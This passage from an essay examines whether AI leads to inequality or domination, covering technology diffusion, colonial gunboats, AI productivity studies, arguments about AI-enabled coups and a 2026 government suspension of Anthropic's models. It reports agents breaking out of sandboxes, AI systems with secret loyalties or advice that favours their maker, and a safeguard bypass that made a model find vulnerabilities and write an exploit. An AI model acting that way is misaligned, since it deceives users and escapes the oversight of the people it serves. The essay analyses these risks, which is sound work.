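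But the World Bank considers cheap adaptation only a partial answer. Few companies control the most advanced models and the chips and data centres behind them, so developing countries could come to depend on technology they do not control. The share of notable new models that developers release openly has also fallen steadily since 2020, so the present good terms may not last.

Some ways of adapting a model leave its users more dependent on the developer than others do. Two clinics could both follow the World Bank's advice by adapting a model to the local language, but if the developer withdraws, a clinic can keep its assistant only if it runs an open-weight model on its own server.

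### How earlier technologies spread

New technologies now reach poor countries much sooner than they once did. The World Bank estimates that the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity about 40 and the internet about 20. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, middle-income countries accounted for half of its traffic. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that traffic shows only that people tried it, and middle-income countries are not the poorest ones. Still, the time before anyone in a country can use a new technology has plainly shrunk.

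What happens after a technology arrives is less encouraging. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) separates the adoption lag, which is how long a country takes to start using a technology, from how intensively the country eventually uses it. On a plot of a country's telephone use over time, a longer lag moves the whole curve to the right and a lower intensity moves it down. Two countries may get their first telephones in the same decade, yet one ends up with a line in nearly every home and the other with a few in government offices.

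Comin and Mestieri's data cover 25 technologies in 132 countries over two centuries, according to a 2013 summary of an earlier version of their paper on the Japanese blog himaginary. Over that time, adoption lags in poor and rich countries converged, but intensity of use diverged. In the 2013 working paper, they put these changes into a model of economic growth and found that the changes account for 80% of the divergence in income between rich and poor countries since 1820. According to the blog, the income gap in the model widened by a factor of 3.2. In the published version, differences in lags explain a significant part of the divergence in the nineteenth century, while differences in intensity explain the divergence in the twentieth.

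AI may be starting to repeat this pattern. The World Bank reports that adoption by firms in developing countries has surged, on one measure to the American rate. The gaps are wider for more complex uses, and between small and large firms. A simple survey would count both a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements and a bank that has rebuilt its lending around AI as adopters. The World Bank also expects AI to raise productivity much less in developing economies than in advanced ones if exposure and adoption stay as they are.

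This record is good evidence that unequal use can last for generations after a technology is available everywhere, but weaker evidence that the inequality will be harmless to freedom. National totals for telephones or electricity don't show who could disconnect whom. Many of the poorer countries were also colonies for much of the period, so they experienced domination as well as inequality. A railway in British India counts as Indian use of railways, although the colonial government largely decided where it ran and whom it served. The model can estimate how much of the income gap was associated with low use of technology, but low use may have been partly a result of foreign rule.

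### Gunboats and machine guns

In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), the historian Daniel Headrick argues that new technology made European conquest in the nineteenth century much cheaper and therefore more tempting. Before steam, European navies could control coasts but had trouble fighting far up rivers. During the First Opium War, Britain used the *Nemesis*, a shallow-draught iron steamer, against Chinese forts and junks around Canton. In 1842 steamers helped a British fleet travel up the Yangtze to the Grand Canal and cut Beijing's grain supply. China soon signed a treaty that gave up Hong Kong and opened five ports to British trade.

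The gap in weapons later grew wider. At Omdurman in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with Maxim machine guns, modern artillery and river gunboats killed around 11,000 Sudanese fighters in a morning and lost about 50 men. Britain then governed Sudan, formally together with Egypt, until the 1950s. This was domination on any account of the term, because the Sudanese could neither check British rule nor escape it.

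The steam engine led to inequality in some settings and domination in others. It made Lancashire cotton mill owners richer than the hand weavers they ruined, and it powered gunboats that let one government dictate terms to another. So the outcome cannot have depended only on how advanced the technology was or how unequally people held it.

One difference is that the mill owner needed other people to work for him and buy his cloth, while a gunboat's crew needed nothing from the people they fired on. The Sudanese lost because machine guns had been slow to spread to them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a version of this point for AI. They explain that their argument from slow diffusion covers the labour market, but that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change how they work. Their optimism about misuse rests on a separate claim, that defenders can benefit as much from AI as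 attackers do if societies invest in resilience. That may be true of software, where the owner of a program can use AI to find and repair a flaw before anyone exploits it, but it gives little reason to expect the same when a state turns AI against people who have no comparable defences.

Another difference is whether the weaker side could get the same technology elsewhere. Ethiopia's emperor Menelik II bought modern rifles and artillery from competing European suppliers, including Italy, and his army destroyed an Italian invasion force at Adwa in 1896. Most African rulers had fewer options. In 1890 the colonial powers agreed in Brussels to restrict the sale of modern firearms across most of tropical Africa. In West Africa, the smiths of the ruler Samori Touré learned to copy French repeating rifles by hand, but they lacked the industry to make enough rifles or ammunition, and the French captured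 him in 1898. Similarly, a country today may have excellent programmers but no advanced chips.

The outcome also depended on whether the weaker side had institutions that could respond. American steamships helped force Japan into unequal treaties in the 1850s, including terms that exempted foreigners from Japanese courts. Japan's government bought ships, hired foreign experts, reformed its laws and army, and ended the exemption in 1899. British workers who suffered from industrialisation could strike and campaign, and in time won the vote, whereas the Sudanese had no vote in the parliament whose army had conquered them.

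Technology only partly explains European conquest. Headrick attributes much of Europe's advance into Africa to quinine, which kept soldiers from dying of malaria, and he later wrote at length about campaigns that failed despite better weapons. European empires also relied heavily on African and Indian troops.

An AI model that answers a bank's customers produces wealth, as a mill's engine did. A model that breaks into another country's power grid or directs weapons can be used to coerce, as gunboats were, and a general-purpose model may be able to do both. Kapoor and Narayanan think that rival states can match the best models within months. If they are right, large states could arm themselves much as Ethiopia did when it acquired the modern rifles it used to defeat Italy in 1896. Most states could not build such a model, though, and would depend on someone selling or publishing one.

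### Who gains when everyone has access

In several early studies, AI helped the weakest workers most, which bears on whether people with equal access to AI would still end up very unequal. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports a randomised experiment with about 450 professionals, in which ChatGPT cut the time needed for writing tasks by 40%, raised quality by 18% and narrowed the differences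 between good and poor writers.

In both studies, people were given a clear task. Business owners also have to decide which problem to work on, and the results for them look different. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They gave a randomly chosen group an AI adviser, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, that offered business advice over WhatsApp. They then compared revenues and profits between the two groups.

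The study found no clear effect on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial performed about 15% better with the AI adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing badly performed about 8% worse. An early version of the study suggested, based on the chat logs, that struggling owners had asked about harder problems. Later analysis gave more weight to which advice owners chose to follow. For example, advice to cut prices and advertise more is easy to follow but can ruin a business with thin margins.

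The trial used a 2023 model, and a better model might ask more questions before recommending anything. The split between stronger and weaker owners is also less certain than an average difference between randomly chosen groups would be. Even so, the result fits Comin and Mestieri's history. Everyone in the treated group received the technology on the same day and at the same price, but they got very different amounts out of it.

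This evidence helps the familiar-inequality position in a way its defenders don't always notice, because it shows that inequality can change without a matching change in power. No one gained power over the Kenyan owners who fell behind. The support agents became more equal to each other, but their employer still controlled the assistant and could still dismiss them. A new agent who owes much of her skill to the firm's software may even find it harder to leave for a job without it.

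### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen very fast. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the lowest price of a model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a broad test of knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a more than 280-fold drop. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task and the level of performance. Few technologies have become cheaper so quickly, and this is probably the best reason to expect that useful AI will reach poor people.

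The cost of using the best systems to the full, by contrast, has risen, mainly because customers can now get better results by buying far more computation. When OpenAI tested its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles in December 2024, raising its score from about 76% to 88% took 172 times as much computing power. Companies can also pay to run many agents at once, or to run them faster. Higher prices per token are not the main cause. At its launch in 2023, GPT-4 cost $30 per million tokens of input and $60 per million of output, which is more than Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2. A customer who wants to keep up with the richest user may therefore see her bill rise every year, even though the cost of matching last year's best system will fall.

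Which of these matters more depends on whether the users compete directly, as a tenant and her landlord do. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observe that in law and scientific research, productivity gains often feed arms races that bring society little benefit. A tenant with a cheap legal agent may be no safer than before if her landlord can afford a hundred better ones.

Rich litigants had better lawyers long before AI, so the advantage that better AI gives them in court is inequality of a familiar kind, at least as long as courts protect the weaker side well enough that it can win a good case. If a landlord's advantage grew so large that he could win any case he chose to bring, his tenant could stay in her home only as long as he allowed it.

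### What the position has to assume

The comparison with earlier technologies holds only if customers can choose among several independent suppliers. Even five companies offer little protection if they all answer to one government, or if leaving one of them means rebuilding a firm's software. Narayanan has become concerned about this kind of lock-in. In the title of a July 2026 essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, he and Akash Kapur warn that AI companies risk locking in business customers as they move beyond selling a mere commodity. This concern is consistent with the idea of AI as a normal technology, because earlier software companies also locked customers in, but it is harder to reconcile with the belief that normal technologies leave people free to go elsewhere.

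The argument also requires diffusion to continue and to reach weaker parties while the technology still matters. Slow diffusion gives societies time to adjust, but it can prolong the first mover's advantage. A developer can use its own models to write software, trade or do research without waiting for hospitals and ministries to adopt them. If it does so quickly while everyone else takes decades to reorganise, the bottlenecks that protect workers from sudden replacement would also widen the developer's lead. The argument is therefore strongest where developers face delays about as long as their customers do, which is likely in medicine, where everyone needs clinical trials, and much less likely in software.

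Finally, states have to answer to their citizens. Most of the checks that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, such as regulation, liability and public investment in resilience, come from governments. The World Bank finds that AI gives states more power, "for better or worse", and that the number of firms lobbying on AI in the United States has risen rapidly since 2018. If a company captures its regulator, or a government uses AI to watch and punish its opponents, the slow spread of AI through the rest of the economy will offer little protection.

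Earlier industrial societies passed this last test only some of the time. When governments made concessions to ordinary people, it was partly because they needed those people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers.

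## The case that AI frees its controllers from needing other people's cooperation

In March 1920, mutinous soldiers occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, as chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his orders, workers went on a general strike, and within a week he had fled. Kapp could take the capital with soldiers, but he could not govern without civil servants and workers. Some researchers think advanced AI could remove this obstacle, because someone who commanded enough capable AI agents could run ministries, factories and armies without other people's help. That person would also have much less reason to care what other people wanted.

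### The argument

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, makes the general case in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an article for a charity that gives career advice. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, apply similar reasoning to the seizure of governments. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Large projects, including taking and keeping power, have needed the work of many people.
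2. Those people could refuse.
3. AI agents will be able to do the work instead.
4. A few people can control the agents.
5. Everyone else will fail to restore the lost checks in time.

If all five claims are true, a few people could gain power that the rest could neither check nor escape.

The argument is about AI that doesn't exist yet. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* focuses on systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning and weapons development. It names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to misuse these systems. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI never improved, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range.

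She is most worried about a future in which a handful of people make all the important decisions. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe a similarly extreme outcome, in which a small group uses AI to disempower most people in a way that nobody can later contest or reverse. On Pettit's account, domination requires neither permanence nor actual interference. So even if the argument fails to show that AI will lead to permanent world rule, it could still show that AI leads to domination.

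In an invented scenario from the 80,000 Hours article, a company called Apex supplies the AI systems that advise an American government council. The systems subtly favour Apex, and by 2035 its executives could seize control of the council. They don't, because the advice already steers every major decision their way. Citizens cannot check the executives' power, even though nobody has staged a coup and elections may still take place.

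### Delegation at scale and competition between agents

Machines have replaced workers for centuries, but the machines' owners have always needed other people. The power loom put hand weavers out of work, but someone still had to tend it, repair it and sell the cloth. Even Britain's gunboats in Sudan needed crews. A user can hand AI agents a whole project, including much of the planning and checking, and add more agents when the work grows. According to Sharp and colleagues, this delegation at scale is one of two features that distinguish agents from earlier tools.

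Money is hard to turn into human labour. As Hadshar points out, workers have particular skills and won't do certain things, organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size, and raising more people takes a long time. Someone who wants more AI labour only has to pay for more copies, at least until chips run out. A billionaire could then turn wealth into work much faster than today, and use that work to gain more wealth.

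The other feature is direct competition. Sharp and colleagues expect agents to negotiate, bid and plan against one another at machine speed, so contests between people would become contests between their agents. A company's agents could use hidden information and false scarcity on customers at a scale no human sales team could match. Someone with many good agents could also send so many submissions to a public consultation that everyone else's would be lost among them.

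Competition makes it harder for other people to restore the balance with their own agents, because good agents are little help against better ones. This supports the argument, even though competition doesn't free anyone from needing cooperation. But a gap between agents, like a landlord's advantage in having better lawyers, is only a difference in degree until the weaker side can no longer win anything that matters. Delegation at scale is a better reason to expect a difference in kind, because a war or a government that needed almost no willing participants would be new.

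### How much the power to refuse has been worth

The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to operate. Hadshar infers that anyone with a large project has had to convince many others that it is at least acceptable. That is often true, but a project can need people without needing their approval. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb, so they could hardly object to it. An Amazon warehouse worker can quit, but this doesn't restrain the company unless thousands of others quit too.

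Rulers can also replace those who refuse. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government removed him, and the army advanced under other commanders. Coups don't always need many participants either. Hadshar notes that a single battalion has occasionally taken over a country because the rest of the army believed the battalion had already won.

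Even then, the new rulers needed the rest of the army to keep obeying them. *AI-enabled coups* points out that dictators also rely on others, such as soldiers and civil servants, to stay in power. The claim that power needs many people is therefore more convincing about keeping power than about taking it, as in the case of Kapp, who took power but could not keep it.

The people whose refusal matters most are often a small elite. Stead and Hobbs describe a ruling coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials who could remove a head of state. Company bosses similarly depend on boards and senior executives. If loyal AI systems did the ruling coalition's work, a leader could carry out his wishes without its cooperation. But such a coalition protects outsiders only if its members care about them or fear them, and British officers at Omdurman, for example, did not refuse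 to fire.

The power to refuse has therefore checked rulers, but unevenly. It gave the Sudanese almost no protection in 1898, because Britain did not need their cooperation to win. If AI replaced soldiers, officials and workers, many more people would be in the same position.

### What one engineer did with 64 agents

Software provides some support for the claim that agents can replace large teams. Jarred Sumner began writing Bun, a set of tools for building JavaScript programs, in the programming language Zig in 2021. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he moved it to Rust, mainly with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, he ran four groups of 16 agents in parallel, and they rewrote 535,496 lines of code in about two days. Every change went through two adversarial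 reviews before the agents saved it. At first none of the new code would compile into a working program, and the agents spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and has an interest in making its model look good. But there is some outside evidence that the rewritten software works. Sumner wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had used the new version since June and that hardly anyone had noticed. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number higher than any official release. This is good evidence that Anthropic put the rewritten software into a widely used product, but little evidence of how easy the code will be to maintain.

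A rewrite of this size would once have taken a team of programmers a long time. But Sumner still had to supervise the agents, forbidding slow commands and reorganising the agents when they made too little progress. The job was also much easier to specify and check than most tasks in running a country, because the old program already did exactly what the new one had to do, and the compiler listed many of the mistakes.

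Programmers had no moral reason to refuse to rewrite Bun, either, so the project is evidence that agents can replace people's labour, but not that they can replace people who might refuse. Sumner also had a model that the public could not yet use, which fits Hadshar's expectation that insiders will benefit first.

The agents did none of the physical work behind the project, such as making chips, building data centres or maintaining the power supply. Hadshar accepts that machines may take over manual work later than office work, and that manual workers could become more valuable in the meantime. She hopes societies would use that period to strengthen their institutions.

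Institutional work has a different kind of limit. An agent can draft a judgment or a budget, but however capable it becomes, only a court or a legislature can give that draft legal force. Someone who already controls the government could change who has that power, so this limit is a better defence against a company than against a president.

It is hard to say how much automation controllers would need before they could do without other people's cooperation. Suppose a port once needed a thousand dockers and now needs twenty technicians to keep its automatic cranes running. The technicians can still stop the port, and each has more bargaining power than a docker had. But the owner has only twenty people to please and can afford to pay them very well. Partial automation may preserve the power to refuse but shift it to a group too small and comfortable to use it for anyone else's benefit.

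AI researchers in a survey cited by 80,000 Hours gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. When the survey asked about all human occupations instead, the date was 2116. The two questions are so similar that neither answer deserves much confidence, and the survey dates from 2023. But the argument doesn't depend on either date, because a leader could escape most checks long before AI could do every job.

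### Who would control the agents, and whether they would obey

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which a few people could come to control an AI workforce. A leader could make a government's or company's AI systems loyal to him personally instead of to the law. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that would be hard to detect. Or a few insiders could keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves.

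The last of these has partly happened, since the most capable models are probably available only to their developers' staff. But a developer's staff is a large group of people with different interests. At present, an executive who wanted to use his company's models for his own purposes would need the cooperation of engineers to train the models, security staff to ignore what he was doing and colleagues to stay silent. These people could therefore stop him, but their chances of doing so would shrink as AI took over more of the company's work.

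A few companies control most AI hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of AI computing capacity. This concentration makes control by a few people easier, because these companies and the governments with authority over them could deny most of the world access to this hardware. But it also makes such control harder, because anyone who wants a vast AI workforce needs these companies to cooperate unless they own the whole chain from chip factory to data centre, which nobody yet does.

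80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

Controllers also need to rely on their agents. In 2026 developers' own agents sometimes acted without authorisation, and a Help Net Security headline presented "less sandbox-breaking behavior" as an advantage of Claude Mythos 5.2. A sandbox is an isolated environment that an agent is not supposed to leave. If leading developers can't always keep their agents inside one, a would-be ruler could hardly be sure that an army of agents would obey.

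This unreliability could deter some people from using AI to seize power. A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who did so would have to trust the AI, because he could not easily use people to control it at the same time. Officers in a human army watch one another, but a ruler who had dismissed his human staff would depend on AI systems to watch other AI systems, and copies of one model might share the same faults.

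But an unreliable agent doesn't protect the public as a soldier with a conscience can. Xu refused because he objected to his orders, whereas an agent that breaks out of its sandbox to finish a task disobeys its developer without protecting anyone. If agents ignored a ruler's orders and took control themselves, people would only have a different master. Developers could train agents to refuse illegal orders, as a soldier might, but they could also remove that behavior the next time they retrained the agents. The unreliability of current agents is therefore a reason to expect fewer attempts to seize power, and more accidents, but it doesn't give the rest of the population a way to check those in power.

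### Rivals and citizens with their own AI

If everyone had capable agents, a small group might gain little by having them too. Sharp and colleagues think widely available agents could compare prices and expose deceptive offers for consumers, help start-ups do work that once took a large staff, and help activists draft policies and run campaigns. Hadshar agrees that if AI increased everyone's abilities equally, it would be no reason to fear concentrated power.

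She doubts this will happen. She expects rich people to buy far more computing power than others, governments and large technology companies to have better data, and the best models to stay in private or state hands. She also expects significant gaps between developers even without an intelligence explosion (a rapid feedback loop in which AI systems build ever better AI systems).

This argument is convincing as a prediction of inequality, but it doesn't yet establish domination. A weaker party can sometimes defend itself with less capable AI, for instance by repairing flaws in its own software. And if several companies have similar systems, each must consider what the others could do.

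AI gives ordinary citizens advice and labour, but not necessarily anything a ruler needs. A citizen could use an excellent AI agent to discover that her government was breaking the law and to write a brilliant complaint. The complaint would have little effect if the government no longer needed her work or taxes and no court could enforce a judgment against it. She could also lose the agent if it ran on servers that the government could shut down.

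Rivals are a better check, but they mainly protect one another, as the colonial powers showed when they agreed to limit firearm sales in Africa. Hadshar similarly thinks that the executives of several evenly matched companies, or the committee in charge of an international project, could together hold far too much power. In Pettit's sense, this is only a risk of domination until they have some arrangement to act together. Competition between developers also wouldn't stop a head of state who bought systems from all of them and had every system made loyal to himself.

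The spread of AI weakens the argument most when the danger comes from a single developer far ahead of its rivals, provided they can catch up. It weakens the argument much less when the danger comes from a government that already controls the police and the army.

### Why almost everyone might fail to resist

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Zershaaneh Qureshi told Hadshar that her main remaining doubt was why people wouldn't stop a handful of others from controlling everything. Almost nobody wants that outcome, she argued. The general public would lose, and so would most billionaires, politicians and employees of the AI companies that came second.

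Hadshar's first answer is that laws, elections and social norms developed over centuries among people who think and act at human speed, and may not cope with millions of fast AI workers. This would be a strong answer if AI improved explosively. But Hadshar also describes slower scenarios that don't require an intelligence explosion, such as a head of state gradually installing personally loyal systems. Opponents would then have years to organise, so something other than speed has to explain why they fail.

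Her second answer is that people may not understand what is happening. They may rely on AI systems that subtly favour the companies that built them, and information about who has the best models or the most computing power may stay secret. Such secrecy already exists. For example, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report.

It is less clear that AI will make people easier to mislead. Qureshi cites research, co-authored by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, which found that most people still get their news from mainstream sources and are harder to fool than many feared. Hadshar replies that in future people will get their news through AI systems, and that misleading judges and journalists could do more damage than misleading the average voter. She also accepts that AI could make it much easier to find out the truth. The danger she describes is serious, but the evidence doesn't yet suggest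 that it is the more likely outcome.

She adds that people may be busy with other things, such as the threat of war, unemployment or a dispute over rights for AI systems. Some surely will be, but people have always had other worries. The Germans whose strike brought down Kapp had recently lost a world war and been through a revolution.

Her most persuasive answer is that the winners could buy people off. AI might make everyone who owns any capital very rich by today's standards, and governments could offer generous payments to everyone else. People might accept the money without thinking much about whether their children would have political rights. Unlike her other answers, this one doesn't require speed, secrecy or confusion.

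Once people have given up the means to enforce such a bargain, the winners have no need to keep paying them. The shrewder billionaires would presumably notice this, but they might still accept, because each person could reason that one refusal would change nothing and would only lose him his share. A bargain that is bad for almost everyone can therefore still attract almost everyone. Hadshar points to a similar failure today, in which companies and governments race to build the most powerful AI although the race may leave most of them worse off.

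Opponents may also have to act early. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of notes from an online forum, divides the existing checks on power into formal ones such as laws and elections, the wide distribution of money and military force, and softer ones such as access to information. Losing one kind makes the others easier to remove. A court can do little against a leader who controls all the armed force, and voters can't punish an abuse they never hear about. Resistance is likely to be easiest while most of these checks still work, but that is also when the danger is hardest to distinguish from ordinary lobbying and corruption.

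Hadshar explains how resistance could fail but doesn't show that it probably would. 80,000 Hours itself calls extreme concentration "far from guaranteed", partly because today's powerful people will fight newcomers if they can see what is happening.

### How experts rated the risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

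"Power centralization" scored an average of 3.47 out of 5 for severity, just behind three risks that tied at 3.49. The experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm (95% confidence interval roughly 12% to 25%) if companies and governments carried on as usual, and an 11% chance if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

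These figures are evidence that many specialists take concentrated power seriously, but the 18% is not the probability of an AI-enabled dictatorship, because Saeri and colleagues counted both "authoritarian lock-in" and a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. Such a loss could occur without any change in who governs. The experts rated only risks in their own areas, which may be the ones they worry about most, and some had volunteered for the study. About 79% came from Europe or North America. They were not trained forecasters, and earlier research has found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. The experts also disagreed more about power centralization than about some other risks, since there are no comparable historical cases from which to estimate a rate.

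The category "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" combines domination with inequality, and its definition mentions increased inequality as a result. An expert who feared a dictator could have given it the same score as one who feared only a few enormous fortunes.

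## The case that dependence on a supplier who can cut access is domination

A government or company that can switch off an AI model has power over the people who rely on it, even without an army of AI agents. Anyone who rents AI is already exposed to this power to some extent, so the case for calling it domination doesn't depend on forecasts about future AI. The case combines Pettit's claim that power can dominate people even when unused with an older idea from sociology and economics, that one party has power over another because the other depends on it.

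### Dependence as the source of power

The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that power is a property of a relationship rather than of a person, since someone who dominates one neighbour may defer to another. He held that A's power over B, meaning the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, equals B's dependence on A (Pab = Dba). B's dependence increases with how much B wants something that A helps to provide, and decreases with how easily B can get it elsewhere. A woman who needs a loan to build a house depends on her bank more if she badly wants the house, and less if other banks will lend to her.

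Suppose an AI service is worth 100 a month to a small firm, after subtracting its price, and switching suppliers has a one-time cost of 20 in staff time. If the next best service is worth 90, a firm that leaves gets 90 − 20 = 70 in the first month, so the supplier can demand up to 30 that month before the firm does better by leaving. If the next best service is worth only 20, a firm that leaves gets 20 − 20 = 0, so the supplier can demand up to 100. The service is worth the same to the firm in both cases, and the supplier can demand more in the second only because the firm's alternative is worse.

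Instead of money, the supplier could demand that the firm hand over its data or stop using a rival's product, as long as complying would hurt the firm less than leaving.

A firm pays switching costs only once, so they matter less the further ahead it looks. Over a year, the firm with the good alternative loses 140 by leaving, or about 12 a month, while the firm with the poor alternative loses 980, or about 82 a month. A high switching cost mostly hurts a firm that can't afford a bad month, but a poor alternative gives the supplier power for as long as the alternative stays poor.

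The supplier also depends on the firm. If the supplier earns a profit of 5 a month from the firm, the firm could make it give up at most 5 a month by threatening to leave. Emerson defines a power advantage as one side's power minus the other's, so the supplier's advantage in the first month would be 25 in the first case and 95 in the second. He adds that equal power doesn't cancel out, since two parties who need each other badly can each control much of what the other does.

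Emerson, like Pettit, holds that power exists as a potential even when nobody uses it. But his equation helps to measure only two of Lovett's three conditions for domination, dependence and an imbalance of power, and not the third, which is whether the power is arbitrary.

The economist Albert Hirschman applied similar reasoning to countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Barry Eichengreen (2026) describes the book's central idea as the "influence effect": a dominant state can arrange its trade so that disruptions hurt its partners more than itself. Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with the farming countries of south-eastern Europe. By 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports. Because Bulgaria accounted for only a tiny part of Germany's trade, it had no comparable threat to make if Germany threatened to stop buying.

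Germany often paid more than the world price, so the Bulgarians gained from this trade. Those gains helped make them dependent, because the better Germany's terms were, the more they stood to lose by selling elsewhere. A cheap and excellent AI service could make its customers dependent in the same way, even if the supplier didn't plan it.

### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable was open to everyone, while Mythos was open only to vetted partners, who at the time belonged to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. The later 5.2 versions had the same access rules, with Fable open to everyone and Mythos limited to vetted partners.

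According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a US government letter ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and a second model for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, describe a private letter from the Commerce Department that required the company to get US permission before any foreign national could use either model. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

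*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) reports that Anthropic had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the order. These countries were friends of the United States, and they lost access along with everyone else.

Because the letter was private, most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic and journalists. The administration cited national security and feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models by using carefully chosen prompts to get around their safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

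The government had a serious case for stopping access. Only Fable's safeguards protected the public from a system that, by Anthropic's own account, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic had warned that without them Fable "could be misused to cause serious damage" (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). It also expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. An official who learned within three days of the release that researchers had got past one safeguard had some reason to stop access first and investigate afterwards. If the bypass had been as bad as he feared, attackers could have done great damage during a slower inquiry.

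Anthropic answered that this bypass was narrow. As the company understood it, the method essentially meant asking Fable to read particular code and fix any flaws, which people who defend computer systems do every day. The vulnerabilities it found were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the single exploit. If so, attackers could still do the same things with other models after Fable was shut down. Anthropic also argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a frontier model, because every safeguard in the industry has weaknesses of this kind.

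Anthropic also objected to the procedure. The letter did not describe the danger specifically, and officials had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so under a statute, through a transparent, fair and clear process based on technical facts.

The company was testing its own product and had a lot of money at stake. But it reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the department that issued the order, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. On the public evidence, the bypass looks minor. The government may have had evidence it didn't share, and outsiders can't rule this out while the letter and the reasoning behind it stay private.

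*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable began returning to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic's foreign Glasswing partners still had to wait for Mythos while the company discussed wider access with officials.

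Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It also promised designated officials early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, adds that Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic may have done all this to get Fable back, but it had worked with the government on testing for almost two years and might have offered much of it anyway.

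### Who was under whose power in June

Lovett's three conditions give different results for Anthropic and for its foreign users.

Anthropic depends heavily on the US government. It can't quickly move its staff and data centres to another country, it relies on federal contracts, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The imbalance of power is just as clear, but the government's power is only partly arbitrary because Anthropic can go to court. In June it was already suing the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute. The order also raised legal questions about whether export controls can cover access to an AI model.

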